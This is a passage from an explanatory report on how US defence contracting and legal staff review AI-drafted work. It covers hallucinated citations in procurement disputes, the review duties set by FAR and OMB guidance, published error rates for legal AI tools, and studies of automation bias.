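Both of those were before the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between contractors and the department. The board warns parties on its website to verify AI-assisted filings independently or risk sanctions. It had also published guidelines on AI by the end of 2025, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Top Five Trends and Takeaways from the FY 2025 ASBCA and CBCA* (2025).

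*DSME Construction Co., Ltd*, the board's March 2026 decision by McIlmail, concerns a contractor in South Korea that was contesting the Army's termination of its maintenance contract. An Army legal team that included three judge advocates found 27 false or misleading citations in the contractor's last brief, 16 of them to cases that did not seem to exist. The contractor blamed its proofreading and never said whether it had used AI. It eventually admitted to ten non-existent cases across three briefs. The Army put the total at 39, but that figure included four citations to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which are not cases. The board struck out the brief and refused to accept a corrected one, partly because the contractor had not been candid about how the errors arose. It did not dismiss the appeal, although the Army had asked it to.

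The dates suggest that such errors are hard to notice, even for lawyers with good reason to look. The contractor filed its opening brief in July 2025, and the Army responded to its arguments in September. The Army's lawyers did not report five doubtful citations in the opening brief until January 2026, after the last brief had made them suspicious. They may have noticed some earlier and let them pass, but McIlmail mentions no earlier complaint.

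Lawyers have to check the evidence as well as the law. In *Huffman Construction, LLC* (2025), a contractor's lawyer repeatedly cited a case that the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals could not find, and the volume and paragraph number in the citation belonged to a different company's case. The same brief referred to a field service report, but the document at the cited place in the file was a letter that did not mention one. The board struck out that brief too.

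In the third case, a government lawyer made the errors. Derence Fivehouse, a retired Air Force colonel and former Air Force civilian attorney, was challenging the department's limits on coverage of weight-loss and diabetes drugs. He told the court that the government's brief contained invented quotations and misdescribed several cases, according to the *Show Cause Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina. The Justice Department lawyer who signed the brief was not a judge advocate. FindLaw reports that Fivehouse looked up the sources and found that some of the quoted words were not in them.

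The lawyer first said that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors* reports that he initially did not mention his use of AI, and that he apologised and offered his resignation at a hearing in March 2026. He had signed the brief, but his signature alone did not show that he had checked the quotations.

### Checking a memo on the use of an appropriation

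The opposing side may check a court filing, but often only the official who asked for an internal legal memo reads it, so the memo's author may be the last person in a position to catch an error.

In an invented example, a unit deployed overseas wants a $400,000 diagnostic system for its trucks, made up of a $100,000 server and 60 handheld testers at $5,000 each. The commander wants to pay from the Army's operation and maintenance appropriation, which Congress provides each year mainly for running costs. Under the division recommended in March 2026, a judge advocate would handle the question because the unit is deployed.

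The judge advocate gives the request to an approved AI tool and asks for a memo. The draft memo lists the purchase as allowed because no item costs more than $250,000, the limit it gives for buying equipment with this money. Fiscal lawyers test a purchase by its purpose, its timing and the amount available, and the judge advocate has to check all three.

| Point in the draft | What the lawyer verifies | What could be missing |
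|---|---|---|
| Purpose: each item is under the $250,000 ceiling | 31 U.S.C. § 1301(a), which limits an appropriation to the purposes Congress gave it, and the ceiling in the current appropriations act | The rule that the parts of a single system count together |
| Time: the money is available until 30 September | 31 U.S.C. § 1502(a) and the period stated in the act | Whether the unit needs the system this year or only for a workshop that opens next year |
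| Amount: the unit has $400,000 left | 31 U.S.C. § 1341, which bars commitments beyond the money available, and the budget office's figures | A separate limit on the same money elsewhere in the act |
| Support: a GAO decision approved a similar purchase | That the decision exists, and that its facts and conclusion match the draft's account | A later statute or decision that changes the answer |

The $250,000 figure is out of date. Congress raised the ceiling to $350,000 for fiscal year 2023, and this example assumes it hasn't changed since. A lawyer who opens the current act will find this error of commission in minutes. Correcting it may make the memo seem safer, since every item still costs less than the ceiling.

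The error of omission reverses the answer. The testers work only with the server, so under the department's financial rules the testers and server together are one system, which costs $400,000. That exceeds the ceiling, so the unit needs money from a procurement appropriation instead. A lawyer could verify every sentence in the corrected draft and still miss this error, because the draft doesn't mention systems and so gives the lawyer no reason to look up the rule.

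If the judge advocate signs the memo and the unit buys the system, the Army will later have to charge the cost to the right appropriation. If that appropriation had no money available at the time of the purchase, the Army may have broken the Antideficiency Act, the law on overspending, and would have to report any violation to the President and Congress.

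## What human review do the rules require?

Contracting staff's duties to review text written by a language model come from several sources rather than a single rule. These are procurement regulations that predate the models, AI guidance from the department and the services, and a government-wide memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies operate.

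### Decisions that only an official can make

US rules reserve some tasks, called inherently governmental functions, for government officials because doing them means exercising public authority. Subpart 7.5 of the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) lists awarding a contract, approving contract documents and voting on a source selection board among these functions. The subpart is meant to keep contractors from doing this work, and it does not mention software.

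Contractors may, within limits, help with the technical evaluation of proposals, as long as officials make the decision. A department could treat a language model as the same sort of help. In the repair-shop purchase, a model might draft a finding that 14 mechanics are too few, and the board members would still vote. But the subpart sets no minimum for what an official must read before voting. As worded, it allows members to accept 40 drafted findings in an afternoon without going back to the proposals.

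A contracting officer's certificate shows who may sign, and the officer must ensure that the contract meets every legal requirement, but here too no rule explains how to check a draft.

The selection authority's duty of independent judgment goes further because it covers how the official reaches the decision. *Source selection decision*, section 15.308 of the codified FAR, also requires the official to compare the proposals against all the solicitation's criteria and record the reasons for any trade-offs, including what the government gains by paying more. The Army supplement's own *Source selection decision*, section 5115.308, requires a single summary document setting out the selection authority's reasoning.

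Defence purchases now follow a revised Part 15, which renumbers the rule. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 15 crosswalk*, a marked-up comparison of the old and new versions, shows the source selection decision at 15.205 and officials' responsibilities at 15.201. The revision also encourages agencies to tailor the complexity of the evaluation and decision to the purchase, while keeping the evaluation impartial and comprehensive. This allows a shorter process, but a board that relied on a summary missing half a bid would have difficulty showing that its evaluation was comprehensive.

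*Disclosure for thee but not for me* (Timm, 2026) still cites the old number, 15.308, as the source of the duty to use independent, documented human judgment. Timm is a lawyer who represents contractors in bid protests.

PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* argues that an agency probably couldn't satisfy 15.308 by filing the "reasoning" that some models print before they answer as the explanation for its choice, because studies show that this text does not necessarily relate to the final output. Even if the text accurately described the model's reasons, the regulation requires the official's own.

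### Army guidance and department policy

Under the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), users should "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". They are responsible for the products and decisions they make with a tool, though not inherently for what the tool produces. If a model invents a clause, the contract specialist is therefore not at fault for the invention, but is responsible if the clause ends up in the solicitation.

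Most of this guidance uses "should" rather than "must". Users should label any document that AI helped to create, but they can decide whether to add a citation. The guidance does require a "robust review process" for these tools, which "may include" human expertise. Read literally, that wording would allow one model to check another with no person involved, though the instruction to users suggests otherwise.

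The Army told Breaking Defense that year that people worked with the models to refine a first draft. A reviewer who does this is partly the draft's author, and may be less likely to notice what it lacks than a colleague who hasn't seen it before.

The 2024 guidance stays in force until the Army replaces it or absorbs it into a regulation. A later memo, the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), adds stricter duties on records. AI system owners must ensure that their systems keep prompts and AI-generated content as official records, in a form that an auditor could trace. But the memo also asks them to determine which parts of an exchange qualify as records. An office could read this as an order to keep everything or as permission to keep only the parts it considers records, and its files would differ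 greatly depending on the reading. The memo also cites a memorandum that OMB had rescinded four months earlier.

The Marine Corps issued its own order on GenAI.mil in January 2026. According to Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a plain-language guide to the order, Marines must evaluate any output critically, verify it before official use and take responsibility for the product. The guide adds that users must independently verify "every fact, citation, and figure". This is closer to a method than anything in the Army guidance, but it only covers errors in what the output says, so a work statement that left out waste oil would pass.

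Department-wide policy is mostly about speed. The Department of War (2026) set out its current AI strategy in a memo dated 9 January. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that the strategy calls for measuring each month how fast priority projects deploy AI, and for a "wartime approach" to removing obstacles in areas including testing and contracting. The strategy also calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. That could make human review harder, because a contract specialist who has learned one model's usual errors may have to learn those of the next.

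More recent guidance covers buying language models rather than using them to make purchases. MeriTalk reports that it directs acquisition officials to put the administration's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" principles into contracts. A vendor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output appears to break them. That might eventually improve the tool, but it doesn't help an officer who has to decide the same day whether a draft is right.

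### Does evaluating proposals count as high-impact AI?

The most detailed requirements are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as M-25-21. They apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
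- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis and federal hiring decisions. Proposal evaluation is not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive, so proposal evaluation could still count as high-impact if it meets the memorandum's definition.

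Timm has "no doubt" that evaluating bids with generative AI qualifies. He argues that a tool directly affects who wins if it disqualifies a bid, ranks it or assigns it weaknesses. His case is strong for a tool that rejects non-compliant bids before anyone reads them. It is weaker for a summary that board members check against the proposal, because AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the decision.

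Losing a $120 million contract certainly has a material effect on a company, but that effect does not clearly match any of the listed items. A bidder could plausibly argue that it lost access to a government programme, and the argument would be strongest if the Army had reserved the purchase for small businesses. An agency could also plausibly reply that selling truck repairs to the government is not access to a programme or a service.

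A use of AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot avoid that category just because an official signs the decision. The classification depends on how much the decision rests on the AI's output. If the board adopts the model's findings almost unchanged, the output looks like a principal basis for the award, even though every member voted.

Each agency decides whether its own use of AI is high-impact. Its Chief AI Officer sets up the process for identifying high-impact uses and can overrule other officials' conclusions. An official who thinks a use in one of the 15 categories presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. Proposal evaluation is outside those categories, so the memorandum does not require that notice for it. Bidders have no say in the decision, and the memorandum gives them no enforceable rights.

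### Whether the memorandum binds the Pentagon

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 exempts the Department of Defense from only some of its requirements. The department does not have to complete the yearly inventory of AI uses or list its most important uses in its public AI strategy, but the memorandum excuses only the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices for high-impact AI. It also excludes AI in national security systems, a category that would not normally include software for buying truck repairs. Timm's statement that OMB's rules exempt the department altogether is therefore too broad for M-25-21.

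The department interpreted the earlier version of these rules in much the same way. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) notes the department's exemption from inventory reporting but commits it to following the risk practices, keeping an internal inventory and issuing no waivers for the time being. The CDAO, which runs GenAI.mil, was then the department's Chief AI Officer.

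If the department classed a proposal-evaluation tool as high-impact, it would have to test the tool before use and assess its likely effects. Someone who had not helped to develop the tool would comment on that assessment, and an official would sign to accept the risk. The department would also have to monitor the tool, train its operators and provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". OMB does not explain what is suitable. The testing covers the AI, but nothing requires an agency to measure how many of the AI's errors human reviewers catch.

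Small pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, and some of the Army's prototypes could qualify. OMB's definition of AI excludes automation that only follows rules written by people, so it probably excludes DORA, the bot that helps check whether a company is fit to hold a contract.

### The reporting gap

Civilian agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, which show that they rarely apply the high-impact label to procurement. Timm counted more than 50 uses of language-processing AI in the 2026 inventories that involved procurement or administrative functions. Only one carried the label, and it concerned claims and financial decisions at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The Department of Health and Human Services did not apply the label to a tool that helps write technical evaluations.

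An agency that labels an AI use high-impact must follow the minimum practices for it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually, while letting them certify some uses of ordinary commercial software in bulk. An agency that omits the label therefore avoids the safeguards and much of the publicity. Timm calls this self-serving. He has a stake in the issue, since undisclosed AI makes his clients' protests harder to prove. Some of the tools he counted may also do nothing more consequential than look up a rule.

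His example from the VA is harder to dismiss. In June 2026 the department's inspector general found that the VA had wrongly left its chatbot, VA GPT, out of the category because leaders had compared using it to using a search engine. That report concerned clinical use, which affects health much more clearly than a procurement tool affects a bidder.

Timm found that only a handful of solicitations warn bidders about AI in the evaluation, and all of them come from the Department of Defense, even though it doesn't have to publish an inventory. National Law Review points out that if a solicitation doesn't mention AI, a company may get its first hint of AI use from the debriefing, the explanation an agency gives to bidders after the competition. In January 2026, in a protest by the company Salient CRGT, the GAO treated an allegation of improper AI use as abandoned. Timm attributes this to a lack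 of evidence.

### The Special Operations Command solicitation

One of those warnings appears in a US Special Operations Command solicitation for a contract under which the command would later place individual orders. According to the wording quoted by Burr & Forman, Timm's law firm, the command may use AI to summarise proposals, check whether they comply with the solicitation, and highlight "areas of potential strength, weakness, or risk". Officials alone will make "all final evaluation judgments and source selection decisions", and the command promises not to delegate decisions to any AI tool.

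This satisfies the rule on inherently governmental functions, at least on paper. The difficulty is the word "final", which covers only the last step of the review. When the government weighs quality against price, strengths and weaknesses are most of what it compares. If the tool highlights nine points in a 200-page proposal, evaluators can judge all nine and still never consider a tenth. The quoted wording doesn't require them to read the proposal before they see the tool's list, or to read all of it at any stage.

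The solicitation also describes the tool as "an output-only system" and adds that "Any generated report data is not saved." This may be to protect the trade secrets in proposals, since a tool that stores nothing is less likely to leak them. The sentence might mean only that the software keeps no copy, in which case evaluators could still save the report in their own files.

But if nobody saves the report, later readers can't compare what the AI produced with how the evaluators responded to it. Suppose the report includes a false claim that a bidder has no night shift, and an evaluator copies it into the board's findings. The record would then contain the error but not show that it came from the AI. The bidder could still use its own proposal to show that the finding was false, but it would have trouble showing that nobody had exercised judgment.

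The Army's 2025 records memo points the opposite way. It covers US Army Special Operations Command, the Army's part of the joint command, but not the joint command itself. Two offices in the same chain of command could therefore keep quite different records of the same kind of evaluation. Burr & Forman advises bidders to ask pointed questions about AI in the debriefing. The firm also calls the disclosure "a step in the right direction", which seems fair because a bidder who has never been told about the tool won't know to ask.

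### Who reviews what

The table follows a large Army purchase in which staff use AI to draft documents and evaluate bids. Some details vary by service and purchase size.

| Reviewer | What they normally see | What they sign | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person using the AI tool | The prompt, the output and any sources they open | Usually nothing | A label, if they add one, and the exchange, if the system keeps it |
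| Office that needs the service | The finished requirements package | The package | The signed package |
| Evaluation board | The proposals, and any AI summaries or draft findings | The chair signs the report | The report, but not always the working papers |
| Selection authority | The reports of the board and the advisory council | The decision document | The official's stated reasons |
| Lawyer | The proposed award and supporting documents | A legal opinion | The opinion and any objections |
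| Contracting officer | The contract and its file | The contract | The contract and its file |
| Independent reviewer, for high-impact AI only | The assessment of the tool, not each output | Comments, while another official accepts the risk | The assessment and comments |

An award can have five signatures even though normally only the evaluation board works directly from the proposals. If the board accepts a false statement about a bid, the statement goes to the selection authority in an official report, then to the lawyer and contracting officer with further approval. Each of them could check the proposal, but the rules don't specify when they should.

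Most of the rules identify the person who decides and leave the checking to that person. They do not specify which passages to compare with the source, how to look for omissions or how much time to allow. They never specified this for documents written by colleagues either, and one procedure could hardly suit both a reminder email and a $120 million award. But a colleague can explain where a figure came from and may have signed for it. A language model can also generate an explanation on request, but it may be no more reliable than the figure.

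### Rules in other countries

Defence ministries elsewhere have broadly similar rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on AI, JSP 936, rests on principles that call for clear human responsibility for AI systems and their outcomes. The UK's Procurement Act 2023 requires public buyers to keep records explaining their material decisions in awarding a contract. The buyer judges which records are sufficient, so the Act does not clearly require a ministry to keep an AI-generated summary.

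Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. Departments score each system's impact on a four-level scale, and a person must make the final decision at the top two levels. The directive also covers software that only assists an official, so it could apply to a bid-scoring tool at the Department of National Defence, unless the tool counted as a national security system. Australia excluded its defence portfolio from the government AI policy it adopted in 2024.

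The European Union's AI Act is more specific about how people should oversee AI. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Those people are also expected to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

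Article 2(3) partly determines whether these rules apply to a ministry's contracting office. It excludes AI that someone places on the market, puts into service or uses "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A tool that a ministry uses only to evaluate bids for missiles would almost certainly be excluded. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers an ordinary commercial chatbot that helps the same ministry buy office cleaning. EU procurement law treats many of a defence ministry's everyday purchases like those of any other public body, which suggests that buying cleaning services is not in itself a military purpose, although the ministry could argue that all its purchasing serves defence.

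The argument probably makes no difference for proposal evaluation, because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III includes recruitment, decisions on public benefits and help for courts in researching the law, but not public procurement. A civilian ministry's bid-evaluation tool would therefore normally fall outside Article 14 too. Recruitment software in a defence ministry would be a better test of the military exclusion, because recruitment is on the list.

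A losing bidder in the EU would therefore do better to rely on procurement law. For ordinary purchases above the EU's value thresholds, Directive 2014/24/EU requires the buyer to write a report giving the reasons for its choice and to keep, for at least three years after the award, enough documentation to justify its decisions. As in the United States, the buyer must explain its decision, but no rule specifies how its staff should check the AI.

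## How often is the AI wrong, and in what ways?

Published error rates for legal and contract AI range from about 1% to more than 50%, partly because researchers count different things as errors. A draft legal opinion can cite a decision that does not exist, cite a real decision that does not support the point, or leave out the decision that settles the question. A study that counts only invented decisions will report a much lower error rate than one that counts all three, even for the same model.

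### Answering legal questions

The most frequently quoted error rate comes from a 2024 Stanford test of commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer. The tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries (Williams, *From Process to Evidence*, 2026). Vendors had marketed some of the tools as free of hallucinations.

Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI products, ran a later test in July 2025. It put 200 questions on US law to ChatGPT and three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians scored the responses without knowing who or what had written them. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the specialist products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. Practising lawyers who answered the same questions without generative AI scored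 lower than all four.

Graders could give partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that one answer in five was wrong. The score also covers only the questions that a product answered. The lawyers may have lost marks for brevity, since they wrote shorter answers and got fewer scores of zero. Vendors could withdraw their products before publication. Legal IT Insider pointed out in *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* that the market leaders were missing, so the test can't show whether the leading tools have improved since 2024.

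Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, used a stricter measure. They asked eight systems 317 questions about the European Union's data protection regulation and a French-language civil code. Each system paired one of four language models with one of two search methods. They then split every answer into separate factual claims and counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference material contradicted it or did not support it.

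On the data protection questions, the best system, GPT-5 with a keyword search, still made at least one hallucinated claim in 20% of its answers. The worst, a small Llama model with a search based on meaning, did so in 48%. GPT-5's rate on the civil code was only 8%, but that number is doubtful because Das and colleagues also report that 17% of the same answers contained a contradicted claim, which should count as a hallucinated one.

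GPT-5's answers on data protection were long, with about 18 claims each, and on average only 1.5% of the claims were faulty. A lawyer reading one of these answers would find nearly everything correct, which makes the occasional faulty claim harder to suspect.

When GPT-5 used the meaning-based search instead of keywords, its rate on the data protection questions rose from 20% to 36%, so two legal offices with the same model could see quite different error rates. On a separate set of questions written by people, the systems did badly when the question contained a false assumption. A contracting equivalent would be "Which form does the contracting officer's representative use to approve a price increase?" The right answer is that the representative has no such power, but a model may name a form.

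### Invented sources, and real sources that don't fit

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured only invented citations, using 92 legal drafting requests given to eight generations of ChatGPT. The more than 8,000 resulting citations were looked up in two legal databases. About 25% of those from the earliest models, in the GPT-3.5 series, were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At that rate, a brief with 15 citations would contain one false citation on average. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so each draft takes longer to check.

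Those rates include only citations to cases that don't exist and citations whose case name and reference number don't match. They leave out real cases cited for claims they don't support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for a wider test, under which a source must support the claim in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and for the kind of proceeding at issue. An accurate quotation from a superseded part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation would fail that test.

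Software can find some of these errors. Liu and colleagues planted mistakes in excerpts from real appeal briefs and had GPT-5 check them with access to legal search tools. It found 84% of the errors overall but only 53% of the wrong page references, and more than half of its warnings were about correct citations. When an Army office has one model check another's draft, as Ask Sage's software does, the draft may still contain errors even if the check finds none.

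### Finding clauses in contracts

Most tests of clause-finding use the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), a public collection of 510 commercial contracts. Law students, trained for the job and supervised by lawyers, marked 41 types of clause in them.

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 102 of these contracts and recorded how often each one wrongly reported that there was no relevant clause. GPT-4.1 did this for 7% of the clauses, and a compressed version of a small open model, Qwen3 8B, for 31%. Small open models appeal to offices with confidential documents because they can run on the office's own computers. A low rate of this error doesn't necessarily make a model accurate. Gemma 3 4B never made it but had one of the worst overall scores, probably because it almost always offered some text as an answer.

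Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, used newer models and all 510 contracts, and reported the two kinds of mistake separately.

| Model | Absent clauses it reported as present | Present clauses it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 18.0% |

Llama had the highest overall accuracy, at 89%, but also missed the most clauses. It missed more than half of the clauses that set an amount, such as a cap on liability. Overall accuracy can be high despite these misses because most of the 41 clause types are absent from any given contract, so a model that often answers "not present" scores well.

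A typical contract in the collection has about 12 of the 41 clause types. At GPT-5.2's rates, a reviewer would receive a list that includes three or four clauses that aren't in the contract and omits one or two that are. Checking each listed clause against the contract would reveal the false entries but not the omissions.

Yadav and Gurugubelli also report that even when a model found the right clause, the text it extracted was wrong in some way in 51% to 57% of cases. That figure is much less certain than the ones in the table because another AI model did the scoring, nobody compared its judgments with those of human experts, and it was instructed to fail any answer that left out an exception. The finding that every model did worse on amounts and obligations than on dates is more believable than the overall error rate.

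They also tried to reduce these errors by having several copies of another model debate each extraction before accepting it. Across 120 contracts, the number of invented clauses fell from 524 to 287, but the number of real clauses extracted with wrong content barely changed, from 642 to 641.

Developers can reduce misses by setting a tool to report anything that might be relevant, but reviewers then spend more time checking the results. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) describes a test of this approach with RoBERTa, an older kind of model that selects passages instead of writing text. The model recovered 82% of the marked passages in 102 contracts, but it returned about 300 candidate passages per contract, and only one in five matched a marked passage. A model that writes text would probably return a shorter list, but its developers face the same trade-off.

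### Summarising long documents

There is no comparable, well-established error rate for AI summaries of bids or contract files. Summaries are hard to score because two good summaries of the same 300 pages can include different facts. A tester has to decide in advance which facts a summary must contain, then count the required facts it omits and the unsupported claims it makes. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026), on summaries of witnesses' sworn testimony, treats hallucination as inherent in the technology. Its approach is to point out omissions and unsupported claims to a human reader.

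The clause tests offer some indirect evidence. According to the AI scorer that Yadav and Gurugubelli used, 24% of Qwen's faulty extractions dropped a condition that was in the contract, while 21% of GPT-5.2's added one that wasn't. Either error could affect who wins a contract. Suppose a bidder for the repair-shop contract promises to fix brakes within three days if the parts are in stock. A summary that drops the condition makes the bid look stronger than it is, and one that adds another makes it look weaker. Defense One reports that Trax International, in its lawsuit over the White Sands award, alleges that AI hallucinations made its bid look weaker, but the complaint alone doesn't establish that they did.

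### False citations in bid protests

Bid protests show which errors reach an official tribunal in bidders' filings. In these cases, the suspected AI users are the companies challenging the government, not the Army or Navy.

The clearest Army case is a protest over MAPS, a $50 billion arrangement for buying professional services. The Army's website rejected a proposal from a joint venture led by the JAAW Group because the files were misnamed, and JAAW protested. The GAO dismissed the protest on 31 July 2026 in *The JAAW Group, LLC*. One case JAAW cited could not be found, and another was real but dealt with different issues, according to Washington Technology's *File-naming blunders doomed MAPS protest, not ambiguities*. The GAO considered the errors consistent with AI use and warned that AI "must only be used with close, careful supervision, factchecking, and citation-checking". It imposed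 no penalty because the protest had already failed for other reasons.

Setty (2026) reports in Law360 that the GAO admonished a bidder for inaccurate case citations, apparently caused by AI use, in a protest over the Navy's evaluation of the bidder's $166 million proposal for IT services. According to the Navy's account in DVIDS's *NIWC Atlantic Task Order Award Upheld Following GAO Protest Denial*, the GAO also cautioned about AI in legal filings when it dismissed Adapt Forward's protests over an order placed by a Navy information warfare centre.

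The GAO went further in a civilian case, *Oready, LLC* (2025), which involved the Department of the Interior. It dismissed a company's protests as an abuse of process because the company had repeatedly cited non-existent decisions or misrepresented real ones. This was a change of approach. Washington Technology (2025) reported that the GAO had published nine decisions with such material since May 2025 and had dismissed the protests in eight of them for other reasons.

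For all of 2025, Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation* counts 23 suspect filings across 12 GAO decisions. Adding the courts and boards that hear procurement disputes brings the total to 31 filings and 20 decisions. The party admitted using a language model in only three of those cases, so in most of the others AI use is inferred from the false citations.

These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many bidders used AI and filed accurate documents, or how many false citations went unnoticed. The same is true of the public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), which lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The 2026 count may be high partly because more lawyers now use AI and more opponents know to look for its mistakes.

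### The Veterans Affairs contract script

A government script made a different sort of error at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a civilian department outside the Department of Defense. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that Sahil Lavingia, an engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a script that used a language model to pick out VA contracts for cancellation. The script labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable".

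The script gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or four to five pages. ProPublica found that the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output.

Anyone with the contract could have corrected a false value in a minute. The cut-off was a more serious fault because it affected every long contract, including those with the right value. If page 30 explained why a hospital needed a service, the model never received that page, and using a better model would not have helped.

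### Why these rates don't carry over to a defence file

Williams, who works for the New York courts, argues that a benchmark is informative about a real task only if the task, document length and document type all resemble those in the test. Defence contract files differ from the test material in most of these respects.

The CUAD contracts came from companies' filings with the US financial regulator, and in most of them the parties were free to negotiate the wording. Defence contracts contain many standard clauses, often cited only by number and title. More importantly, CUAD tests whether a model can tell if a clause is present, while a contracting officer also has to know whether it should be. Gill describes a bid protest over a contract reserved for small businesses, from which the agency had omitted the clause that limits subcontracting. A model could have correctly reported that the clause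 was absent without identifying this as a problem.

Error rates also depend on local templates. The review agent in the repair-shop example missed waste oil because its template came from an office-cleaning contract. The same model might have caught it with a better template, so an error rate measured at one Army office may not hold at another. Scanned pages and complicated tables also cause problems, and Williams warns that results on clean text do not apply to a 500-page scanned record.

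Outside researchers can't easily measure how often these tools are wrong, because a public test set made from real bids would expose companies' trade secrets to competitors. A department can test its tools on its own restricted files, but others can judge the result only if the department publishes at least the method and the totals.

A defence office may also use a different model from the ones in these studies. Companies have since replaced most of those models, and an office may have approval only for an older or smaller one. Newer models are not always more accurate either, since GPT-5.1 invented citations about five times as often as the best version of GPT-4o. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT's citations were better than those of the specialist products only on questions that depended on the latest guidance, where it had the advantage of searching the web. A defence tool with a fixed library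 could therefore be weakest on the rules that the acquisition overhaul has just changed.

No defence department appears to have published error rates for its own contracting or legal tools. One defence contracting article on DVIDS advises staff to aim for a "70-90% product" that a professional then finishes, but that is a drafting target, not a measurement. An office testing its own tool would need a fair number of documents to get a useful result. If it checked 100 required clauses by hand and found that the tool had missed none, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%.

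## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Human reviewers catch some errors in machine-made work, but the share they catch differs greatly between experiments. In a hospital study, five out of six doctors deleted a treatment that an AI draft had invented. In an online experiment, fewer than four in ten people answered a hard question correctly when the chatbot they consulted got it wrong.

Williams argues that studies of legal AI count how often a tool fails but do not measure how likely a person is to notice the failure. The evidence therefore comes mostly from similar work, such as law students checking court files, freelancers researching contract law, and doctors editing notes. None of these people was a contracting officer or a judge advocate.

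### Early work on automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, says autopilots did not eliminate crashes, partly because crews became complacent and imperfect guidance impaired their decisions. It quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence or think carefully about the evidence they have.

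Later studies found the same habit in hospitals. In one, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In another, false alerts from prescribing software led to more prescribing errors overall.

The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the accuracy of very experienced readers still fell from 82% to 46%.

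These figures may not carry over to contract review, because a contracting officer can look up a clause number, whereas rating a mammogram is a matter of judgement. But the officer will only look up the number if they doubt it.

### The default-judgment study

A court can issue a default judgment, a ruling in favour of the party that sued, when the other party never responds. In California, many of these cases come from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 debt-collection requests a year. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each file, which runs to about 55 pages, and check it against more than a dozen legal requirements.

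*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Three trained law students checked each case separately, and their majority answer on each requirement counted as correct. In 4% of the cases, they found a major defect, such as an expired claim, that should have prevented the judgment. In 10% they found inconsistent amounts that should have reduced it, and in 32% errors that the debt buyer should have had to correct before judgment.

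The sample included 92 randomly chosen requests (the paper also gives this number as 96). The court had granted all of them, although six had major defects. Ordinary human review caught none of those six.

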